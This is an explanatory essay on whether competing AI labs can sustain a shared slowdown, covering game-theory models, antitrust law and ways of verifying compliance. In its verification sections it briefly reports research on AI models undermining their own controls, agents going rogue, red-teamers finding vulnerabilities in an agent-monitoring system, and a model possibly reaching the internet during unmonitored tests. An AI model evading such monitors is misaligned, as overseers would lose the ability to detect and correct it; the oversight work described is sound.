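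In Gan's example, the agreement is worth keeping for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. These figures depend on an illustrative scenario and assumed costs, so they are not forecasts. The model does give a reason to expect that agreements between close rivals will be harder to sustain. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The leading American labs are only a few months apart.

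The formula also holds only if rivals carry out their threat to race. If they think a race could kill them, they may prefer to forgive the cheater and negotiate again, and a lab that expects forgiveness has less reason to comply. The formula leaves out mistakes too. A lab might see a rival release a better model than expected, wrongly conclude that the rival had cheated, and respond in a way that destroys a rule everyone had kept.

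### Labs outside the rule

An outsider that never signed a rule can still weaken it. If signatories slow down, some of their customers may switch to the outsider's models, which lowers the profit from complying. The following table shows the effect when D is 140, P is 70 and δ is 0.9, assuming the outsider gains only from the signatories' restraint. A signatory's profits from cheating or from an open race therefore stay the same.

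| Signatory's profit while complying (C) | Longest delay the rule survives |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5 periods |
| 90 | 3 periods |
| 80 | 1 period |
| 70 | None |

The signatories may therefore start cheating one another well before the outsider catches up. If they all know when that will happen, the rule may fail even sooner. No one can punish a breach once the rule has ended, so each lab has a reason to cheat shortly before that date. Since each lab expects the others to do this, it has a reason to cheat a little earlier still.

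Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give the clearest measure of how close the outsiders are, and the best of these models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag from the date when a closed model available to the public first reached the same benchmark score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind. It comes from Amazon, which is also an outsider because it did not sign the White House Accord.

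Other estimates put the gap at four months or more. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* cites a Mozilla report that gives the same figure for Chinese models. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare their models for public tests, so private tests may measure general ability better.

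The gap also changes with every release. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on a leading index (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Anthropic released the stronger Fable 5.2 less than three weeks later. The companies may have better unreleased models, and Raschka notes that private models may have reached these scores earlier.

Amodei's limit is that American labs should not slow down by more than their lead over China, so the delay it allows depends on the estimate of that lead. A six-week delay across the American industry could use up 45% of a 93-day lead, but only about 15% of a nine-month one.

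Adding labs can make the problem worse even if none of the new ones is close to the front. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares three racing labs with three labs under a common rule. Getting from AI that can automate the engineering work of building AI to AI that surpasses human experts in every field takes the racing labs 18 months and the labs under the common rule 69 months. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way.

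Gan also applies this model to the White House Accord and finds that it would not change the pace of the race, because the rewards for going faster stay the same. Requiring every lab to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, while a rule holding every lab to a common pace would lower it to about 4%. The 75% figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the top of a range. The comparison between the two policies is more informative than either percentage.

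### Responsible Care, a shared rule without penalties

The chemical industry has tried a shared rule on a large scale. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans viewed the chemical industry favourably, down from 30% a decade earlier, and most did not distinguish between companies. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, made its Responsible Care programme compulsory for members.

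The programme had six codes covering more than 100 management practices, from preventing pollution to preparing for emergencies. Companies had to work on reducing waste, but each chose its own targets. Every year they assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive, which no outsider had to check. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when researchers first tested the programme's effects.

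In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. The records covered 1987 to 1996, including the years before the programme began. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of product. About 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

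Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members of the programme. Members improved no faster than other companies, and in the main analyses they improved more slowly. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. They therefore warned against concluding that the programme did harm, but were more confident that it did not make members improve faster.

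The industry as a whole did cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. The improvement sped up after 1990, but mainly among companies outside the Responsible Care programme. One possible explanation is that the programme drew public attention to companies that had not joined, while members could point to their membership. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, later used the programme to illustrate two familiar dangers of voluntary schemes. Poor performers may join to improve their image, and members may stop making an effort once they are in.

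Later studies reached mixed conclusions. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) examined 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, using statistical methods to account for companies choosing whether to join. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list this study and King and Lenox's among those that found such programmes counter-productive, but also cite research that found other voluntary schemes effective against pollution.

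The results for accidents were more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used data on 2,963 plants and found that membership improved safety. A company has a stronger interest in preventing an explosion, which can destroy its plant and kill its workers, than in reducing emissions that mostly affect other people. AI labs may likewise be more willing to follow a shared rule when breaking it would put their own business at risk.

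By 2002 the industry had replaced the programme's original codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* records a larger change in 2005, when every participant had to obtain independent certification. This addressed the problem of companies assessing their own compliance, though a certificate matters more if a company loses something by failing to get one.

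The American nuclear industry had set up a stronger system earlier. The industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, could report its findings to the government regulator. It did so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite researchers who judged the institute highly successful, but note that it covered fewer companies and that regulation had reduced competition between them. AI also has few leading companies, but they compete fiercely.

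King and Lenox suggest that a voluntary rule may need well-informed outsiders to penalize companies that break it. The law required chemical facilities to report their emissions, which made it possible to judge the companies, but no comparable public record exists of what happens inside AI labs. Antitrust law also often limits how far competitors in a trade association can punish one another for breaking an agreement, which is one reason the chemical industry relied on gentle pressure.

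## May competing labs lawfully bind one another?

Antitrust law exists to keep companies competing, and a pact to slow down is an agreement to compete less. American labs can probably share incident reports or agree on common tests at fairly low legal risk. If they jointly delayed their models, however, customers could sue them for damages and the government could prosecute. Congress gave unions an exemption from antitrust law, so they can enforce rules that would get companies into trouble.

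### When a promise between competitors is illegal

The Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains someone, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has applied the ban only to unreasonable restraints. Customers who prove a violation can recover three times their loss. Individuals can also face up to ten years in prison, though prosecutors usually bring criminal charges only over deliberate cartels.

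An agreement among competing labs to delay releases can affect customers much as a cartel's agreement to produce less does, even if the motive is safety. Suppose three labs plan to release better models in March. Each would normally keep to that date for fear of losing customers to the other two. If all three agree to wait until September, none loses customers to the others, and the public pays for older models for another six months.

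Courts condemn some agreements outright, or "per se". Price fixing and shared limits on output are in this group because they almost always harm buyers, and the companies cannot defend them by pointing to good intentions. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason":

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition.
2. The companies show that it also benefits competition, for instance by creating a product that none of them could offer alone.
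3. The plaintiff tries to show that the companies could have achieved those benefits with a less restrictive agreement.

It is uncertain which method a court would apply to a joint delay for safety reasons. A plaintiff would call the delay a limit on output. The labs would reply that judges have little experience with such agreements and should examine an agreement's effects before condemning it.

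The closest American precedent is a 1969 case in which the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers and their trade association of agreeing for years not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. It alleged, among other things, that they had agreed not to install certain devices before a date that suited them all. The companies settled that year without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on the government's legal theory. The carmakers had allegedly held back a safety improvement, whereas the labs would be holding back something they consider dangerous. But the complaint in both cases is that rivals agreed on how fast to improve their products.

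### The unions' exemption and its limits

Film studios that jointly refused to deal with any producer who had not signed their contract would risk an antitrust case. SAG-AFTRA's members, under Global Rule One, refuse to work for any producer who has not signed the union's contract. The Clayton Act of 1914 declared that human labour is not an article of commerce and protected peaceful strikes, but the Supreme Court soon read it narrowly. In 1932 the Norris-LaGuardia Act stopped federal courts from issuing injunctions in most labour disputes.

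The Supreme Court combined these laws into a broad exemption in *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941). Carpenters at the Anheuser-Busch brewery in St Louis had lost a dispute with another union over who would install machinery. They struck and called for a boycott of the company's beer, and the government prosecuted their leaders under the Sherman Act. The Court ruled for the carpenters, holding that a union is exempt if it acts in its own interest and does not combine with non-labour groups, and that judges should not ask whether its aims are wise or selfish.

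The condition about non-labour groups matters most for AI. In *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), a New York electricians' union joined with local manufacturers and contractors to keep equipment made elsewhere out of the city. The union lost its antitrust exemption because it helped businesses control their market. Labs therefore could not make a pacing agreement lawful by getting a researchers' union to sign it.

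The exemption also applies only to employees. In 1983, lawyers who defended poor clients in Washington, D.C., as independent contractors refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court ruled their boycott illegal outright in 1990, although it accepted that better pay might have improved the defence of the poor.

Researchers employed by a lab would be in a stronger position, even if their motive was not pay. In 1980 American dockers refused to load cargo for the Soviet Union in protest at its invasion of Afghanistan. The Supreme Court held in 1982 that the Norris-LaGuardia Act protected this refusal from an injunction, but in a separate case that year it held that the boycott broke labour law's ban on pressuring companies that have no part in a dispute. Researchers could perhaps refuse together to train their own employer's next model, but they would take a bigger legal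 risk if they persuaded a cloud company's staff to cut off a rival lab.

### Dress designers and engineers

Four weeks after *Hutcheson*, the Supreme Court decided *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941). American dress manufacturers had formed a guild to stop other companies from copying their designs, a practice the law did not clearly forbid. Members refused to sell to any shop that stocked copies. About 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate, more than half of them only because the guild threatened to cut them off. Guild members sold more than 60% of women's garments above a certain wholesale price, so most fashionable shops needed their goods.

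The guild was good at enforcement. It sent shoppers into stores to look for copies, ran tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy, circulated the names of uncooperative shops and fined its own members for selling to them. The Court treated this as evidence against the guild, calling it "in reality an extra-governmental agency" with its own courts and punishments. It also refused to consider whether copying was wrong. Even if copying had been illegal, the manufacturers had no right to punish it by boycott.

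Wide reach, reliable detection of breaches and heavy sanctions make a private rule among competitors effective, but they also give its members more power to restrict trade. A pact with none of these features might be lawful because it would achieve little.

The second case, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), concerned safety. The Society forbade its members to discuss prices until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap, careless designs and endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to weigh that danger. Under the rule of reason, courts consider whether an agreement helps or harms competition, and companies can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. If competition among engineers is dangerous, Congress has to decide what to do about it.

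Labs that agreed to slow down would make almost the same argument as the engineers. They could try to recast it as a claim that customers want trustworthy AI and that shared safeguards make the product better. That argument might justify a common test whose results buyers could compare. It would be much less convincing for a delay that each lab would abandon if it had to compete, since the whole purpose of the delay is to remove competitive pressure.

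Neither decision makes every private code illegal. The Court accepted in the engineers' case that some ethical rules promote competition, as a rule against lying to clients might. The Bangladesh Accord required brands to stop buying from unsafe factories, but it is easier to defend than a pacing pact because the factories were the brands' suppliers rather than their rivals, and the brands still competed to sell clothes.

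### Buist v. Anthropic

A lawsuit over pacing began six days after Dario Amodei's essay. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued on 18 September in the federal court for Northern California, seeking to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. The named plaintiffs live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

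The plaintiffs allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition. On this theory, subscribers pay the same price for a service that improves more slowly. The plaintiffs are asking for triple damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement.

The plaintiffs' evidence is unusual because it consists only of executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' endorsements as acceptance. The plaintiffs also say that the coordination began to take shape months earlier (Eastman, 2026, *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement*).

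The complaint emphasizes the companies' own statements about antitrust law. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Two days later, in Stan's account, Sam Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew the risk and went ahead anyway. But asking for a waiver can also show caution, and working together on safety could mean comparing security tests rather than agreeing on how fast to develop AI.

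Associated Press reports that the plaintiffs accept the companies' right to ask Congress or the White House for regulation, and even for an antitrust exemption. The complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The Sherman Act's ban on agreements does not stop a lab from delaying its own model for its own reasons. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an analysis written by ChatGPT-5.6, describes this difference between independent decisions and collective restraint as the central point of the complaint.

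The plaintiffs must satisfy *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) before they can demand internal documents. The Supreme Court held in that case that a complaint must allege facts that make an actual agreement plausible. Similar behaviour by competitors is not enough, because each may have had its own reason for it. Lehane's confirmation of joint work helps the plaintiffs meet this standard. The endorsements help less because they were vague.

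Harm will also be hard to prove. Anthropic and OpenAI went on releasing stronger models after the alleged agreement, so the plaintiffs would have to show that better ones would have arrived sooner without it. But a company's lawyers would worry even about a weak case, because small losses could add up to large damages. In a hypothetical case where ten million subscribers each lost $1 of value a month for a year, the damages would be $120 million, or $360 million after tripling, and a court could make any one of the companies pay the whole sum.

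The claims are still allegations. The plaintiffs need to show an agreement. A reciprocal commitment would have been one, but the labs' best defence is that they never made one. Anthropic may have had this in mind when it stressed that its November delay was unilateral.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, has pursued companies for inviting a rival to collude, even when the rival didn't accept. In 2006 it settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had explained on a public call with analysts how the company would end a price war if its only competitor cooperated. That case was about prices, and an essay on public safety is different, but a lab that announces exactly how long it will wait if its rivals do the same is taking some risk.

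### The request for an exemption

Amodei had asked for a limited measure that would let labs hold certain safety conversations without the government taking part. The companies' later request seems to have been broader. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The headline indicates that the administration thought the companies wanted to protect their position from competitors.

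The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had raised the same objection on 15 September. He said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Regulation could keep new companies out while the exemption let existing ones stop competing. Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

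The two requests are more worrying together than either is alone. A voluntary slowdown gives newcomers a chance to catch up, so it is a poor way to protect a monopoly. If a law also made newcomers slow down, or imposed costs that only large companies could afford, the leaders could slow down without losing their lead. Ferguson's objection is much weaker against an exemption that covers only reports of dangerous incidents.

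Critics of the administration also distrust the request. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, of the law firm V&E, is more sympathetic to the labs but also doubts that they need a waiver for much of their work. Miller argues that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

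In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether labs that coordinate on safety need special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that hardly any wanted Congress to write an exemption. The most common view was that the antitrust agencies should explain what they would allow. Some thought courts could already tell real safety work from a cartel, and one suggested leaving the matter to a standard-setting organisation. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that harmed competitors.

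Another expert saw a flaw in relying on existing law, because if labs admit to suppressing competition for safety, a court would have to weigh the lost competition against a different kind of benefit, which the engineers' case arguably forbids. This objection seems more convincing for a pacing pact. The more optimistic experts are probably right about tests and incident reports, where labs would not have to give up competing.

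### What each available route would permit

Before they act, labs can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter or the FTC for an advisory opinion. They would describe their plan, and the agency would say whether it currently intends to challenge it. A favorable answer could reassure labs that want to exchange incident reports or hire the same evaluators. But the agency could later change its position, and a state government or a group of subscribers could still sue. The present agencies are also unlikely to approve a joint slowdown.

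Labs could agree on tests through standard-setting bodies. Courts generally accept technical standards if the process is fair and companies remain free to ignore the result, but they have punished companies that manipulate the process. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the antitrust laws applied to them, even though the vote had followed the association's rules.

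A 2004 law gives standard-setting bodies some protection from antitrust suits. Courts must judge their work under the rule of reason, and a body that has notified the government pays only actual damages rather than triple. But the law does not protect the companies that take part. A similar law covers joint research projects, though not promises to restrict each member's separate research. These laws could therefore protect labs that work together on a better test for dangerous capabilities, but would offer little protection for an agreement on when to train.

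A government can also bring the labs together, but its approval is not enough to protect them from antitrust law. In the 1930s oil companies bought up surplus petrol to raise its price, and argued that federal officials had known about and accepted the scheme. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) because the companies had not used Congress's procedure for getting approval. The White House Accord has the same weakness, because the president's support does not exempt any standards its signatories agree on at their meetings.

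The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on supplies for national defence, does contain such a procedure. Officials can sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors if they find a threat to national defence and the attorney general finds that no plan less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Companies then have a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under the agreement. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Using it to slow an industry down would be new, and the administration that mocked the labs' request would have to start the process.

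Congress could settle the matter by passing a law. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a proposed bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks. According to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), senators had also tried to include a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. An exemption could permit anything from security conversations to a joint delay, depending on its wording.

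A law requiring every lab to meet the same pacing rule would carry even less antitrust risk for the labs, because they would be obeying the government rather than agreeing with one another. They can lawfully lobby for it together, since the Supreme Court has long protected joint requests to government from antitrust liability. But the rule would no longer be a private commitment, and it would bind foreign labs only as far as American law reaches them.

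### European law has to allow it too

An American exemption would not protect the labs in the European Union. Article 101 of the EU's main economic treaty bans agreements that restrict competition in the EU market, even if the companies are based elsewhere. It expressly mentions agreements that limit "technical development". The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

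The Commission applied this ban to a case much like the American smog dispute. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed, in technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust, not to compete by cleaning it better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission accepted some of what the engineers had discussed, such as standardising the filler neck for the cleaning fluid. European labs could likewise expect more tolerance for a common reporting format than for a common limit on progress.

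European law has an exception for agreements that improve products or promote technical progress. Consumers must get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction must be indispensable, and real competition must remain. Labs might meet these conditions for shared safety tests. To justify a joint delay, they would have to show that no milder measure would work.

EU judges have also been willing to consider aims beyond competition, which sounds more promising than the American engineers' case. In *Wouters* (2002), the European Court of Justice upheld a Dutch rule against partnerships between lawyers and accountants because it reasonably protected lawyers' independence. But in its 2023 judgment on football's Super League, the court made clear that this reasoning does not save agreements whose object is to restrict competition. A pact to slow technical progress might well be such an agreement.

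### Which commitments carry the most risk?

The estimates below assume that the labs act without a special exemption. The details of an agreement could change them considerably.

| Joint commitment | Legal risk | Why | How labs could reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share reports of safety incidents | Low | Each lab can fix faults sooner and still decides for itself what to release | Leave out prices, release dates and training plans |
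| Use common safety tests | Low to moderate | Customers can compare models, but the tests could unfairly exclude a rival | Let outsiders help to write the tests, and let each lab decide how to respond to its results |
| Release no model that fails a common test | Moderate to high | A quality standard becomes a shared limit on what customers can buy | Use clear, published criteria and an independent tester |
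| Delay releases until an agreed date | High | Rivals directly limit output and technical progress | Get a legal exemption in each market, or have governments impose the delay |
| Refuse to deal with a lab that breaks the rule | High | Competitors use their combined power to punish another competitor | Leave the punishment to a public authority |

Labs might try to lower the risk by signing separate contracts with the same evaluator or cloud company instead of with one another. This works only if each lab would have signed regardless of what the others did. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among five book publishers, although each publisher had its own contract with Apple. The publishers knew that the plan depended on their rivals signing too. A pacing contract that took effect only once every major lab had signed would closely resemble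 that arrangement.

Binding arbitration would not make an illegal pact enforceable either. A tribunal might order a lab to pay for breaking a promise to wait, but the lab could then ask a court to refuse to enforce the award on public policy grounds. The European Court of Justice ruled in *Eco Swiss v Benetton* (1999) that national courts must treat a breach of the EU's ban on restrictive agreements as such a ground. A promise to admit embedded evaluators would be much safer to arbitrate, because a lab can keep it without agreeing to compete less.

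## How could a breach be found, and what could it cost a lab?

Anyone can test a model after its release and read what the lab publishes about it, but outsiders can't watch a training run or use a model that a lab keeps for its own researchers. A rule on pacing would mostly concern this hidden work. Enforcing it would take someone with access to the lab and someone able to impose a serious penalty for a breach.

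A lab's public and private accounts of the same work can differ. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version: its central estimate was just below two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. People who had only the public version could not tell how close the judgment was.

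There are five main ways to learn more, and a lab can obstruct all of them.

| Method | Access it needs | Who bears the cost | How a lab can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| External auditor | Documents, test results and interviews | Usually the lab | Pick a lenient firm or set a narrow scope |
| Embedded evaluator | Internal models, records and staff, for months | Donors or the lab | Restrict what evaluators see or publish, or send them home |
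| Incident reporting | The lab's own monitoring records | The lab | Fail to look, or call the incident minor |
| Staff who speak out | What employees see at work | The employee, who may lose the job | Secrecy rules and dismissal |
| Measuring computing use | Records of chips, electricity or cloud bills | The lab, its supplier or a government | Spread work across sites or mislabel it |

### Auditors chosen by the lab

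The White House Accord calls for each signatory to engage an external auditor or evaluator. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A lab could therefore ask the firm that helped design its safety controls to judge them, or choose a scope that leaves out the worst risks. Desai's company, Schellman, sells such audits and could gain from stricter standards, but the criticism is easy to confirm because the commitments fit on one page.

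Even an independent auditor needs something definite to check. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with detailed accounting standards. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI safety has no equivalent. Labs rarely make standardised claims that an outsider could verify or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control.

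METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how staff used its models, and METR objected to the sample size and to the coarseness and framing of the questions. An auditor could check much more easily whether a lab had waited a fixed number of days.

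### How far have the labs let evaluators in?

Anthropic announced on 15 October, a month after Dario Amodei's pledge, that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

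Under Anthropic's own standard, evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is a debatable choice because in December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to help customers use Claude. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with it.

In two reviews of Anthropic, METR could publish less of the evidence when it had more access. For one review of the August risk report, METR saw only Anthropic's internal version, and Anthropic could veto or redact whatever METR wrote. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing. METR saw far more for its autumn assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic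 removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could still give its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had redacted material. A shared rule could work despite such redactions if evaluators could announce a breach publicly and show the evidence to an arbitrator in confidence.

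Sam Altman had said OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access, but it has not. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months, with limits on what they can see. They will study whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review the company's own alignment tests.

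NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praised the choice of assessors but agreed that their access fell short. OpenAI presented the pilot as a way to meet the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

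By early December Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits could prevent Apollo from determining whether the models might act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Apollo could complain publicly because it had insisted on the right to explain the conditions of its work. This right makes it harder for a lab to restrict an assessment quietly and then advertise the result, though it does not restore the access.

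Rival companies have accepted the same evaluator before. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside the companies. But that was a single exercise, and a rule on pacing would need evaluators inside the companies all the time.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to people at the labs, and no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority. The objection about authority is the strongest. METR can hire more people, and its *Updates* records about $71 million in new funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, but METR can't enter a lab that refuses to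 admit it. After a review in 2025, METR warned that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game them.

Labs also have a legitimate reason to be careful about giving evaluators access, because attackers could steal the labs' secrets from an evaluator's computers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for using public models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

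### Reports from labs and their staff

Incident reporting doesn't require outsiders to visit a lab, but it depends on the lab looking for problems. Anthropic reviewed its own tests only after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic had run its cyber evaluations without the monitoring it uses on public models. Anthropic halted all of these evaluations on the day it found transcripts suggesting possible internet access. OpenAI's disclosure thus led Anthropic to find a problem of its own, which is a good argument for sharing reports.

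A lab can't report what its monitors miss. In October METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several new vulnerabilities.

Employees may notice breaches that monitors and visitors miss, and may report them if they feel free to talk. OpenAI's dismissal of three members of its safety team tested that freedom. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for its independent inquiry. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

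*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives each researcher's account of the dismissals. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She replied that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking to the press and feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

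OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini there was a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face inquiry. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI gave no details that would let outsiders judge these claims.

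Either account could be right, and OpenAI needs to protect its secrets. But employees who don't know which conversation was forbidden will probably say less to evaluators, even if the dismissals were fair. One of the researchers' fears has not come true, because OpenAI made METR one of its four assessors the following month. Their fear of narrower access seems more justified after Apollo's complaint.

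California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks when they report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone with suitable authority inside the company. The list does not include outside evaluators or journalists. An agreement to admit evaluators should therefore state in writing what staff may tell them and bar the lab from punishing anyone who stays within those terms.

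### Counting chips

Large training runs are hard to hide completely. A lab that ran 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% of their capacity for 30 days would perform about 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold for heavier duties in the EU's AI Act. The chips would also draw tens of megawatts of electricity. Cloud companies already meter such use for billing, so checking it would cost little.

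These records are much better at showing how much computing a lab did than what it was for. The same chips can train a model, serve customers or run thousands of small experiments. A lab could split a training run among several suppliers or describe it as customer traffic. Labs that own their data centres would have to let someone inspect their records. Measuring computing power could reveal a secret training run, but checking compliance with a rule about how researchers use an existing model would require other evidence.

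### Who could make a breach expensive?

A company that supplies chips or cloud computing could stop a lab's training directly, but most of these suppliers also invest in labs or compete with them. In a November 2025 deal, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. Microsoft already owned about 27% of OpenAI. Google sells computing power to Anthropic, has invested in it and builds competing models. Amazon is in much the same position.

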